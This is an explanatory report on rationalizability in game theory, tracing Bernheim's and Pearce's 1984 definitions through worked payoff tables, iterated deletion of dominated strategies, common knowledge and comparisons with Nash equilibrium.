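# Bernheim–Pearce rationalizability: reasoning about others' beliefs in games, and its limits

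## Strategic choice before 1984: beliefs, best responses and equilibrium

Rationalizability is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome depends on several people's choices. It describes what a rational person may do in such a situation knowing only that everyone involved is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently published the concept in 1984 as an alternative to Nash equilibrium, the standard tool for predicting play. A choice is rationalizable if the player can defend it with beliefs about what the others will do, while believing that the others can defend their choices in the same way. It may still turn out badly, because the player may have guessed wrong about the others.

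Strategic choice is difficult because it leads to a regress. Ann's best choice depends on what Bob will do. Bob's choice depends on what he expects Ann to do, so Ann has to think about his expectation, and then about what he thinks she expects him to do.

The classic illustration comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, hires a special train to overtake him. Holmes's train stops only at Canterbury before Dover. If Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects that, he will stop at Canterbury, and Holmes should stay on. The economist Oskar Morgenstern used the story in 1928 and 1935, and he and the mathematician John von Neumann gave it numerical payoffs in *Theory of Games and Economic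 Behavior* (1944).

Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, gives those payoffs. Holmes gets −100 if the two men end up at the same station, 50 if he reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, and 0 if he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, which leaves Holmes alive but still in England. Moriarty's payoffs are the reverse. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, both men choose at random. Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, and Moriarty does so with probability 0.4. They therefore meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is why von Neumann and Morgenstern, in their 1944 book, call Holmes "as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves London, a line quoted in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*.

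Morgenstern also observed in 1935 that real people do calculate how their behaviour affects others and how others' behaviour affects them, but that "the chain of surmised mutual 'reactions' breaks off comparatively soon". Liu and Ziegler (2025) use the remark as the epigraph to *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*. Rationalizability describes players for whom the chain never breaks off, so how well it describes other people depends on where and why their chain breaks.

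### The vocabulary, in one small game

Ann chooses a row in the table below and Bob chooses a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | w | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

Ann and Bob are the *players*, and the rows and columns are their *strategies*. Neither learns the other's choice before choosing. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that this is an assumption about what the players know, not about when they choose. Here a strategy is a single choice, but in games with several stages it is a plan for every situation the player might face.

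A *payoff* measures how much a player likes an outcome, all things considered, not how much money she gets. Bonanno (2015) illustrates this with a British television show in which two contestants each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never brings in less money than splitting, so a rational contestant who cares only about her own winnings steals. But one who prefers a fair division to a larger sum for herself should split if she expects the other to split. We therefore can't say what a rational contestant does without specifying her preferences. The payoffs in Ann and Bob's table already include everything the two care about.

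A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among strategies with fixed probabilities, like Holmes's 60–40 split. Theorists disagree about how to interpret it. The player may actually decide by tossing a coin or rolling a die, or the probabilities may only describe other people's uncertainty about what the player will do.

A *belief* is a set of probabilities, adding up to 1, that a player assigns to the other's strategies. A strategy's *expected utility* is the average of its payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play w and z. Then Top has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, Middle has 0.5 and Bottom has 2. Bottom is her *best response* to that belief because it has the highest expected utility. If she were sure of w, her best response would be Top.

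This report uses "rational" only in the sense of the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave axioms for choice under uncertainty. As Bernheim (1984) summarises it in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, a rational person maximises expected utility under some probability assessment that fits all the information the person has. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker later argued that games need no other concept of rationality, because Bob's choice is one more uncertain fact for Ann, like the weather. The difference is that Ann can reason about how Bob decides.

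A strategy is *justifiable* if it is a best response to at least one belief. All three of Ann's strategies are justifiable, because Top is best against w, Middle against x and Bottom against z. For Bob, w is a best response to Top, x to Middle and y to Bottom, but no belief about Ann justifies z.

### Deleting dominated strategies

The table shows that Bob does better with w than with z whatever row Ann chooses, since w gives him 2, 1 or 1 and z always gives him 0. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the other player might do. A mixture of strategies can also dominate. Suppose one strategy gives 1 in each of two cases, a second gives 3 and 0, and a third gives 0 and 3. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, but a coin toss between them gives 1.5 on average in both cases.

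*Weak* dominance requires only that a strategy never give a lower payoff than another and sometimes give a higher one. Unlike a strictly dominated strategy, a weakly dominated one can be a best response to some belief. If z is left out of the table, for example, Top gives Ann a higher payoff than Bottom against w and y, but both give 1 against x. If these were her only two strategies and she were certain of x, Bottom would be a best response.

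Deleting one strategy may make others deletable in the game that remains. In Ann and Bob's game, the deletions continue for three rounds.

The first round eliminates z. This requires only that Bob be rational, because w is better for him than z whatever he thinks Ann will do.

Round two eliminates Bottom, which was good for Ann only because it would give her 4 against z. With z gone, Middle gives her a higher payoff than Bottom against each of w, x and y. This step requires Ann to believe that Bob is rational. Her own rationality isn't enough, because if she assigns probability three quarters to x and one quarter to z, her expected payoff is 1.75 from Bottom and only 1.5 from Middle.

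Round three eliminates y. It appealed to Bob because it gives him 4 if Ann plays Bottom. Against Top and Middle it gives him 0, less than either w or x. But to rule out Bottom, Bob must believe that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational. A rational Bob who suspects that Ann thinks he is irrational may well choose y.

No strategy can be deleted in round four. Ann still has Top and Middle, and Bob still has w and x. Each round used one more layer of belief about the other person, and theorists later generalized this pattern into a theorem.

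Iterated deletion of dominated strategies is older than rationalizability. In his 1958 Oxford thesis, published as a book in 1969, Robin Farquharson proposed repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies and treating those left as possible choices. Hammond regards this as closely related to what Bernheim and Pearce did.

### Common knowledge, and certainty that may be wrong

Three rounds required only a few levels of beliefs about beliefs, but a larger game may require more. To justify any number of rounds, theorists assume that the players' rationality is *common knowledge*: everyone knows that the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in *Convention* (1969), a book about how conventions sustain themselves. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, defined it mathematically in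 *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

The separate layers are not pedantry, as Holmes's train shows. Suppose Moriarty sees Holmes board and Holmes doesn't notice him. Both men know that Holmes is on the train. But Holmes does not know that Moriarty knows, so he has no reason to think of getting off at Canterbury, and he rides on to Dover. In the version that Hammond gives of von Neumann and Morgenstern's model, Holmes sees Moriarty, sees that Moriarty sees him, and sees Moriarty seeing him do so, and the guessing game only starts there. (In Doyle's story, Hammond adds, Holmes is travelling disguised as an elderly Italian priest, and it is not at all clear that Moriarty sees him.)

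Aumann's definition replaces the endless list of "knows that" with a single check. We list the possible worlds and, for each one, the worlds a given player could not tell apart from it. Starting from the actual world, we add every world that Ann or Bob cannot rule out there, then every world that either of them could not rule out in one of those, and so on until there are no more to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world collected.

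Knowledge in this sense cannot be mistaken, since nobody in the model ever rules out the actual world. This is a demanding standard when applied to another person's rationality. Ann may be certain that Bob is rational, rule out z, choose Middle, and then see him play z, in which case she did not know that he was rational. For this reason, as Liu and Ziegler note, most of the modern literature refers to belief, meaning probability 1, rather than knowledge. Bernheim assumed common knowledge of rationality in Aumann's sense. Later authors usually assume *common belief in rationality*, in which everyone is certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on, and any of them may be wrong.

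### Nash equilibrium

Deletion leaves four possible outcomes in Ann and Bob's game, any of Top and Middle with any of w and x. Nash equilibrium is more demanding. John Nash, then a twenty-one-year-old doctoral student at Princeton, published it in 1950 in a paper of one page, whose history Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, traces. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only his or her own. For two players, a pair (a\*, b\*) qualifies if

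u_Ann(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_Ann(a, b\*) for every strategy a, and u_Bob(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_Bob(a\*, b) for every strategy b,

where u stands for a player's payoff, or expected payoff if anyone randomises.

Top with w is an equilibrium, and so is Middle with x. In a third equilibrium, Ann plays Top with probability 2/3 and Bob plays w with probability 1/3. Each player's mixture leaves the other indifferent between the two surviving strategies. Each player's expected payoff is 5/3, which is less than that player would get in the worse of the other two equilibria for them.

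Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof pairs each list of strategies with all the lists that are best responses to it. An equilibrium is a list that is a best response to itself, and Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.

The result covers far more games than von Neumann's earlier theory, but Giocoli points out that it requires more foresight from the players. Von Neumann had solved two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss by having each player make the worst case as good as possible. This *minimax* strategy doesn't require a player to foresee anything. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, his expected payoff is −40 wherever Moriarty goes. In Nash's theory each player has to anticipate the other's move correctly, and nothing in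 the definition explains how anyone could. Ann, for example, cannot tell from the table whether Bob is thinking of w or x.

Nash addressed the problem in a section of his thesis that was omitted from the published version. One of his two interpretations, "mass action", concerned large populations whose members play the same game many times against random opponents and learn from experience which strategies do well. They need no insight into each other's minds, or even full knowledge of the game. This may explain equilibrium among drivers or traders, but not between two people who meet once. His other interpretation concerned rational players. If theory yields a single rational prediction and the players can work it out, that prediction must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some player would depart from it. This argument does not apply to Ann and Bob's game, which has no single rational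 prediction.

Economists were slow to adopt Nash equilibrium. Giocoli cites a count of only 63 citations of Nash's 1950 paper from 1966 to 1983. Giocoli thinks this was partly because the concept required more foresight than postwar economists were willing to assume people had.

### The doubts

In *Games and Decisions*, their 1957 survey of game theory, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa saw a problem with calling a player irrational for departing from equilibrium. In a passage that Bernheim quotes, they conceded that the opponent might depart from it too, in which case it would be rational to be "irrational".

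Suppose a textbook recommends Top and w in Ann and Bob's game, and both have read it. Bob is willing to play w only if he thinks Ann will play Top with probability at least 2/3. If he gives Middle a probability above 1/3, x is better for him. Ann should switch to Middle if she gives x a probability above 2/3, and Bob may expect Middle because he thinks Ann expects x. Both can therefore depart from the recommendation without making a mistake in reasoning or playing a dominated strategy.

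The four surviving cells form Battle of the Sexes, which Luce and Raiffa discussed in the same book, with 1 added to every payoff. Hammond asks how an observer should interpret a failure to coordinate. If Ann plays Top and Bob plays x, they may have been following the mixed equilibrium and had bad luck. Or each may have expected the equilibrium he or she preferred. The second explanation is at least as natural, and in it both players choose sensibly given their different expectations.

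The economist Daniel Ellsberg had raised a related objection in 1956, a year before Luce and Raiffa. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, describe him as almost obsessed with how poorly game theory handled uncertainty. He criticised the minimax strategy, which suits a player who mainly wants to limit losses. A player with a definite opinion about the opponent may reasonably choose differently. If Holmes thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Moriarty will race to Dover, getting off at Canterbury has an expected payoff of −20, half the loss that the recommended mixture guarantees. In Doyle's story, Holmes hides at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's special train rush through. Hammond suggests that Holmes had grounds for expecting Moriarty to go to Dover, since Moriarty needed to get there in time to stop a quick escape and could still hope to catch a slower traveller later. Hammond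 therefore doubts that randomising is good advice in so complicated a situation, although he also considers the model too simple.

According to Bernheim, little work of this kind had been published by the early 1980s, though much more had been passed on orally. Most theorists concerned with games that have several equilibria worked on *refinements*, extra conditions meant to rule out implausible equilibria while keeping Nash's framework. A few started from the players' beliefs instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names a 1979 paper by Armbruster and Böge as arguably the earliest example, and Wolfgang Spohn followed in 1982. Bernheim and Pearce also started from beliefs, and dropped the requirement that the players' expectations agree.

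## Bernheim's 1984 argument and definition

Bernheim's paper grew out of a chapter of his doctoral dissertation. *Econometrica* published it in July 1984, immediately before Pearce's paper. Bernheim begins by asking why anyone should expect players to reach equilibrium.

### No force towards equilibrium

Bernheim suggests that economists favor equilibria because they usually have in mind some process that moves a system to a resting point. In a competitive market, that process is the movement of prices, which links one day's trading to the next. A game played once has no such process, because each player decides only once, without knowing the other's decision, and so has no chance to improve their forecast.

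Bernheim thinks that playing similar games repeatedly need not lead players to equilibrium. If they are unaware of the repetition, nothing connects one round with the next. If they are aware of it, they are playing one larger game, in which each player's strategy is a plan for all the rounds, chosen once without knowing the other's plan. Their choices may converge over the rounds without their plans being in equilibrium.

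This argument doesn't cover people who learn from past games without planning the whole series. Crawford (2012), in *Lecture Slides*, describes players who adjust their strategies based on their payoffs in analogous games. They may reach an equilibrium of the game they repeat, though not of the larger game that describes the entire process. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, write that regular participants can know how the others behave if they observe a steady pattern. Nash's "mass action" was an early version of this idea, which fits repeated situations such as driving better than one-off situations such as Holmes's on the train.

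Bernheim accepted that dynamics are easy to generate once one stops assuming full rationality. He studied one such process, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which each player makes a best response to what the others did in the previous round. He proved that in a finite game these players eventually use only rationalizable strategies, wherever they start, though they may never reach an equilibrium.

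### Equilibrium as a psychological hypothesis

Equilibrium may still be a good prediction if it stands out enough that everyone expects everyone else to expect it. Bernheim's clearest example is players who talk beforehand and reach an agreement that nobody can enforce. An agreement on anything other than an equilibrium is worthless, since someone will gain by breaking it. If they agree on an equilibrium, each expects the other to comply and therefore complies. Even then, a player could rationally break the agreement because she expects the other player to break it, because she thinks he expects her to break it, and so on. Bernheim considers this improbable in such a setting, but the reasoning is logically consistent. He adds that the talks are presumably a game too, so the argument for equilibrium may assume its conclusion.

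Bernheim borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to discuss players who cannot talk. Two people have to meet in New York City without having arranged a place. Two New Yorkers go to Grand Central Station, two tourists go to the Empire State Building, and both pairs generally succeed. But suppose a New Yorker has to meet a tourist, and each knows where the other would normally go. No place stands out any more, because the New Yorker could head for the Empire State Building, but the tourist may have reasoned the same way and gone to the station.

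Bernheim then asks the reader to imagine playing a game against him. The reader might abandon the equilibrium strategy, expecting something unconventional from someone who would write such a paper. Or Bernheim might guess that the reader will play the equilibrium, and play it himself. "The question is one of psychology, not rationality," he writes. He thinks real people may be better described as trying to outsmart each other than as all seeing equilibrium as the obvious choice.

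The problem is worse when a game has several equilibria. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol face a game with two. Ann may think that Bob expects one and Carol expects the other. Her best response to that combination may belong to neither equilibrium, and Bob and Carol may reason about her in the same way. Theorists working on refinements at the time hoped to single out one equilibrium in each game. In Bernheim's view, even a rule that always did so would be a hypothesis about psychology, and it would describe real people only if they already found the equilibrium it selected obvious.

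### The two premises

Bernheim therefore asked what follows from rationality without any assumption about what stands out. He started from two premises:

1. Players treat the choices of the others as uncertain events.
2. All players obey Savage's axioms, and this is common knowledge.

He also took the payoffs to be common knowledge, but only to keep the analysis simple.

Ann's probabilities for Bob's choices must therefore fit everything she knows. By the second premise, she knows that Bob has probabilities for her choice and does whatever is best given them. So she contradicts herself if she gives any chance to a choice of his that no belief about her choice could justify.

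If Ann supposes that Bob expects her to choose Top, she must also be able to explain that expectation by saying what he could think she expects of him. Common knowledge of rationality means she cannot leave a belief unexplained at any level. A strategy is rationalizable if the player can justify it through an endless series of such conjectures.

### The four-by-four game

Bernheim's example gives each player four strategies. His player A is Ann, who chooses the row, and his player B is Bob, who chooses the column. The same table appears in an exercise in the chapter *Rationalizability* of Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook.

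| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a1** | Ann 0, Bob 7 | Ann 2, Bob 5 | Ann 7, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **a2** | Ann 5, Bob 2 | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 5, Bob 2 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **a3** | Ann 7, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 5 | Ann 0, Bob 7 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **a4** | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob −2 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 10, Bob −1 |

The only equilibrium is a2 with b2, which gives each player 3. When Ann plays a1 or a3 and Bob plays b1 or b3, they are in a guessing game. Bob gets 7 if the numbers match, Ann gets 7 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing.

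Ann can defend playing a1 by saying that Bob will play b3, which would give her 7. Bob would play b3 if he expected a3. He could expect a3 if he thought that Ann expected b1, and Ann could expect b1 if she thought that Bob expected a1. The cycle a1, b3, a3, b1 can repeat indefinitely. The same reasoning can start at any point in the cycle, so it can be used to defend all four strategies. Every forecast in the cycle is certain, which Bernheim calls unrealistic and assumes only to simplify the exposition.

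Ann's defence of a1 requires her to think that Bob is wrong about her, since she plays a1 and believes he expects a3. Crawford uses a similar game with three strategies each, and remarks that the beliefs behind its non-equilibrium choices "differ wildly across players and levels". In the equilibrium chain, Ann expects b2, thinks Bob expects a2, thinks he thinks she expects b2, and so on, and all these beliefs are correct. But Ann can consistently think that Bob is mistaken, because he cannot observe what she is about to do.

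No belief justifies b4. It gives Bob 1 against each of Ann's first three strategies and −1 against a4. A coin toss between b1 and b3 would give him 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 on average, which is more in every case. So whatever Bob believes, b1 or b3 has a higher expected utility than b4. *Solution of Problem Set 5*, a worked answer to the textbook exercise, also gives an argument without the coin toss. If Bob thinks a4 is more likely than not, b3 is better than b4, and otherwise b2 is better than b4.

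Ruling out a4 takes one more step, because a4 is justifiable. It gives Ann 10 against b4, and it can be her best response if she gives b4 a probability of at least 3/13, about 23 percent. But she knows that Bob is rational, so she must give b4 probability zero. Against the other three columns, a4 gives her 0, while a2 gives her 5, 3 and 5.

The cycle also shows how Cournot's process can fail to reach equilibrium. If Ann and Bob start at a1 and b1 and each responds to the other's last move, they move to a3 and b1, then a3 and b3, then a1 and b3, and back to the start, so they never play a2 or b2.

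Bernheim says that whether the first and third strategies are reasonable choices depends partly on whether one is a "true believer". In their favour, he points out that if both players use only these strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, compared with 3 in equilibrium. Both would therefore be glad to rule out their equilibrium strategies if they could.

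This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. If Ann thinks b1 and b3 are equally likely, a1 and a3 each have an expected payoff of 3.5, but a2 gives her 5. She should play a1 only if she thinks the probability of b3 is at least 5/7, or about 71 percent. Bob needs to be equally confident about Ann's choice before he plays b1 or b3. Exactly one player wins in each cell of the guessing game, so their true chances of winning add up to 1. If both are at least 5/7 sure of winning, at least one of them must be overconfident.

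Each of them also has a reason to leave the guessing game. If only Ann switches to the middle, she gets 5 and Bob gets 2. If both switch, they are back at 3 each. This is the pattern of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players end up worse off because each does what is individually better. Bernheim says that two aggressive players could avoid their equilibrium strategies through "psychological predisposition". This is a psychological hypothesis, as is the claim that equilibrium is salient. His main point doesn't depend on it, because Ann violates none of Savage's axioms if she plays a1 when she is 80 percent sure that Bob will play b3.

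### Systems of beliefs

In his formal definition, Bernheim uses finite lists of players to keep track of who thinks what about whom. If Ann is playing a game with Bob and Carol, her list (Bob) stands for what she thinks Bob might do. The list (Bob, Carol) stands for what she thinks Bob thinks Carol might do, and (Bob, Carol, Ann) for what she thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Ann might do. A list for player i may not begin with i, and no name may appear twice in a row. Ann therefore has two lists of length one, four of length two, eight of length three, and so on.

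A *system of beliefs* Θ for player i assigns to every list δ a set Θ(δ) of strategies belonging to the last player on the list. A strategy s is in Θ(i₁, …, iₙ) if

i thinks it possible that i₁ thinks it possible that … iₙ will choose s.

The restrictions on the lists exclude Ann's conjectures about her own conjectures, which Bernheim considers meaningless. She can still have beliefs about what Bob thinks she will do, because the list (Bob, Ann) is allowed. Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019) explain in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* that Ann does not need the excluded conjectures, because her best choice depends on what Bob does, and what he does depends on his beliefs about her.

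They also proved a related theorem about the logic of belief. It concerns statements that alternate between people, such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes it will rain". Suppose we add the assumption that someone who believes a thing believes that she believes it, and someone who doesn't believe it believes that she doesn't. This makes no new alternating statement provable. The result fails for knowledge, which, unlike belief, cannot be mistaken.

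Up to this point Θ could contain any conjectures at all. A system of beliefs is *consistent* if it passes the following test for every list δ and every strategy s in Θ(δ). Call the last player on the list j. There must be a probability distribution μ over the strategies of j's opponents such that

- s is a best response for j to μ, and
- μ gives probability 1 to strategies in the sets Θ(δ, k), where k runs over j's opponents and (δ, k) is the list δ with k added at the end.

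If Ann thinks Bob might choose s, she must also attribute to him a belief that makes s optimal, and that belief may include only choices she thinks he considers possible. The same applies further down every list. Bernheim also requires the opponents' choices to be independent under μ, which makes a difference only with three or more players.

A strategy of player i is *rationalizable* if, for some consistent Θ, it is a best response to a belief that gives probability 1 to strategies in the sets Θ(j) for i's opponents j. It is *point-rationalizable* if this holds for a consistent Θ in which every set has exactly one member.

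In the four-by-four game, Ann can justify a1 with the system Θ(Bob) = {b3}, Θ(Bob, Ann) = {a3}, Θ(Bob, Ann, Bob) = {b1} and Θ(Bob, Ann, Bob, Ann) = {a1}, with the same four sets repeating after that. This system passes the test at every level, so a1 is point-rationalizable. To justify a4, Ann would need a system with b4 in Θ(Bob), but no distribution μ makes b4 a best response.

The sets may also have several members, and each member may be justified by a different μ. If Ann thinks b1 and b3 equally likely, she can suppose that Bob will play b1 if he expects a1 and b3 if he expects a3. She doesn't need a single expectation that makes both best for him.

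### Three descriptions of the same strategies

Nobody could check an infinite system of beliefs entry by entry, but Bernheim proved that, under mild conditions, two other methods find the rationalizable strategies.

One definition of rationalizability uses a self-justifying set of strategies. Choose some strategies for each player and call the collection B. Let Λ(B) be the collection of all strategies that are best responses to some belief that the other players will choose from B. The rationalizable strategies form the largest B for which B = Λ(B). This equation means that every strategy in B is a best response to some such belief, and that every best response to such a belief is in B.

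In the four-by-four game, a2 and b2 together satisfy the equation, but they are not the largest collection that does. The four strategies of the cycle justify each other but don't satisfy it, because a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose either of their two strategies in the cycle will prefer a2 or b2. Adding these gives a1 to a3 and b1 to b3, which is the largest solution. The textbook chapter *Rationalizability* makes the search easier by requiring only that every strategy in the collection have a justification inside it. The union of two collections that meet this condition also meets it, so a largest one exists. Finding one such collection that contains a strategy, such as the cycle, is then enough to show that the strategy is rationalizable.

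The other way is to delete strategies in rounds. We first delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief. We then delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies, and repeat this step without end. The strategies that survive every round are the rationalizable ones. In the four-by-four game, we delete b4 in round one, a4 in round two, and nothing after that.

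The three methods agree in a finite game. If a consistent system of beliefs supports a strategy, we can collect that strategy and all the others that appear in the system. Each has a justification within the collection, so the collection justifies itself. Deletion never removes any of these strategies, because a strategy must lose its justification before it is deleted, and each justification here depends only on strategies in the collection. When deletion ends, every survivor is a best response to a belief about other survivors, and we can combine these beliefs into a consistent system.

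The last step needs more care in infinite games, so Bernheim assumes that each player's strategy set is *compact*, which for sets of numbers means it is bounded and includes its end points, and that payoffs are *continuous*, so they never jump. Under these assumptions, he proves that the three descriptions agree and that every player has at least one rationalizable strategy. He proves this first for point-rationalizable strategies, where the argument is simplest.

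Compactness and continuity guarantee that every forecast has a best response, so each round of deletion leaves a non-empty set, which is again compact. Each of these sets lies inside the one before. By a standard theorem, nested non-empty compact sets have at least one point in common, so some strategies survive every round.

Bernheim must still show that the surviving strategies justify each other. If a strategy survives every round, some forecast justified it in each round, but this might have been a different forecast each time, and each might have dropped out later. To rule this out, Bernheim takes all the forecasts that justify the strategy and looks at which of them remain after each round. These sets are also compact and non-empty, and each lies inside the one before, so at least one forecast survives every round and justifies the strategy.

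Unlike Nash's existence proof, this one uses no fixed-point theorem and doesn't require players to randomise. Holmes and Moriarty have no equilibrium without randomising, but all of their choices are point-rationalizable because their guesses about each other's station form a cycle like the one in the four-by-four game.

The assumptions matter. In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt considers two firms with no costs that each name a price above 0 and up to 100. The cheaper firm sells 100 minus its price, and in a tie the two share the sales. If a firm expects its rival to charge more than 50, its best price is 50. If it expects 50 or less, it has no best price, because undercutting the rival by a smaller amount always earns more. Round one therefore deletes every price except 50. But against a rival who charges 50, a price of 49 earns 2,499 and a price of 50 earns only 1,250, so round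 two deletes 50 as well and leaves neither firm with a strategy.

This happens if we compare each strategy with all those in the original game, as Bernheim does. Pearce compared it only with the strategies still remaining. Under Pearce's method, deletion stops at 50 because neither firm has another price left to compare it with. Apt shows that the two procedures always agree when strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, which explains why the difference went unnoticed. For games in general, he considers Bernheim's version the meaningful one, even though it can delete every strategy. He takes an empty result to mean that the players have no rational strategy. He also cites a two-player game that Lipman constructed in 1994, in which one more round still deletes something after infinitely many rounds.

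Bernheim compares his procedure with the older deletion of strictly dominated strategies. The two give the same result for two players. He adds in a footnote that with more than two players, the outcome depends on the order of deletion. This is wrong for strict dominance in finite games, since the chapter *Rationalizability* proves that neither the order nor the speed of deletion matters. The order does matter when deleting weakly dominated strategies.

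### Pure and mixed strategies

The definition works whether or not players can randomise, so one might worry that the answer depends on which of the two we assume. Bernheim shows that in finite games it hardly does. Let Rᵖ be a player's rationalizable strategies when nobody can randomise, and Rᵐ the rationalizable strategies, including mixed ones, when everybody can. Then

Rᵖ ⊆ Rᵐ ⊆ C(Rᵖ),

where C(Rᵖ) contains all random mixtures of the strategies in Rᵖ. Everything that was rationalizable without randomising remains so, and any new mixed strategy is a mixture of strategies that were already rationalizable.

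This is because Ann's expected utility depends only on the probability of each of Bob's choices. It makes no difference to her whether Bob tosses a coin between b1 and b2 or has already chosen one and she can't tell which, so she can hold the same belief in both cases.

Not every mixture of rationalizable strategies is rationalizable, though. A coin toss between a1 and a3 gives Ann 3.5 against b1 or b3 and 2 against b2, and a2 is better in all three cases. A mixture of a1 and a2 is rationalizable, because if she assigns probability 5/7 to b3 and 2/7 to b1, both strategies have an expected payoff of 5 and a3 has 2. In general, a mixed strategy is rationalizable if a single permissible belief makes every pure strategy in the mixture a best response.

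Many people find mixed-strategy equilibria hard to accept as descriptions of behaviour. Under Bernheim's definition, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability in such an equilibrium is rationalizable by itself, so Holmes can sensibly get off at Canterbury without choosing at random.

### Can rationality alone rule out more?

In the paper's abstract, Bernheim claims that "no rationalizable strategy can be discarded on the basis of rationality alone". For any rationalizable strategy, we can write out the whole chain of beliefs behind it, and everyone in the chain maximises expected utility, so a critic would have to object to one of the beliefs.

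The economist Mark Machina gave Bernheim an example that casts some doubt on the claim. Two players each name a positive whole number. The lower number wins 1, the higher loses 1, and a tie gives both 0. Bernheim says 1 is the only choice that makes any sense, yet every number is point-rationalizable. Naming 1,000 is a best response if the opponent will name 1,001, which is a best response to 1,002, and so on. Unlike the cycle, this chain never returns to its starting point, but each choice in it is still justified by the next.

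Much of the trouble comes from the lack of a highest number. Suppose the players may not name a number above a million. A million is then never a best response, since naming 1 gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Once a million is deleted, 999,999 is the highest number left and is deleted for the same reason. After 999,999 rounds, only 1 remains. Without the limit, the deletions cannot start because there is no highest number to delete.

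Bernheim attributed the problem to weak dominance. Naming 1 is never worse than naming 1,000, and it is better unless the opponent names a number above 1,000. A player who names 1,000 must therefore be certain that the opponent will name a higher number. Bernheim considered this certainty implausible but not irrational, and he pointed out that Nash equilibrium also permits weakly dominated strategies.

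For those who want to exclude such choices, he proposes a refinement called *perfect rationalizability*. It requires every player to give each available strategy at least some tiny probability, as if by mistake, and assumes that this is common knowledge. These minimum probabilities then shrink to zero. Only 1 survives in Machina's game. He says the refinement makes sense only if we think of people as capable of mistakes.

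His claim is false if a rational person never completely rules out anything another person is able to do, because a player could then discard 1,000 without any appeal to psychology. But this stricter view of rationality fits badly with his second premise. In the four-by-four game, Ann has to rule out b4 completely because she knows that Bob is rational.

The claim also depends on Savage's axioms being weak. They require Ann's beliefs to be consistent with each other and with what she knows, but they don't require her to have evidence for a high degree of confidence. She may be 80 percent sure that Bob will play b3 without being able to say why. Anyone who thinks rational people need grounds for such confidence will want to rule out more than Bernheim does.

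Bernheim also claims in the paper's abstract that every strategy a rational player could justify is rationalizable. This follows from his premises when there are two players, but with three or more it also depends on his requirement that a player treat the others' choices as independent. He defends the requirement by arguing that two people who cannot affect each other choose independently by definition, and that any communication between them should be part of the game. However, Savage's axioms do not require a player to believe that the others' choices are independent.

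## Pearce's 1984 definition, strict dominance and correlated beliefs

In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), Pearce asked what we can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and the information they have. He arrived at the same concept as Bernheim by a shorter argument. Much of his paper is about games played in stages and players who are cautious as well as rational, but his basic definition covers players who choose simultaneously.

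He made three assumptions, which Zoble (2025) quotes in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*:

1. A player who has no objective probabilities for another player's choice forms subjective ones that do not contradict anything the player knows.
2. Each player maximises expected utility given those probabilities.
3. The structure of the game is common knowledge, including the strategies, the payoffs and the fact that every player satisfies the first two assumptions.

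These amount to much the same as Bernheim's assumptions, although an earlier version of Bernheim's paper also allowed for players with incomplete information.

### The definition by rounds

Deletion in rounds, which Bernheim derived from his systems of beliefs, is Pearce's definition. He started from a finite game in which players may randomise. Let Mᵢ(0) contain all of player i's strategies, including mixed ones. Round t keeps a strategy s from Mᵢ(t−1) if there is a belief for which

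- s has at least as high an expected payoff as every other strategy in Mᵢ(t−1), and
- each opponent j plays some random mixture of strategies in Mⱼ(t−1), independently of the other opponents.

The strategies kept form Mᵢ(t). A strategy is rationalizable if every round keeps it.

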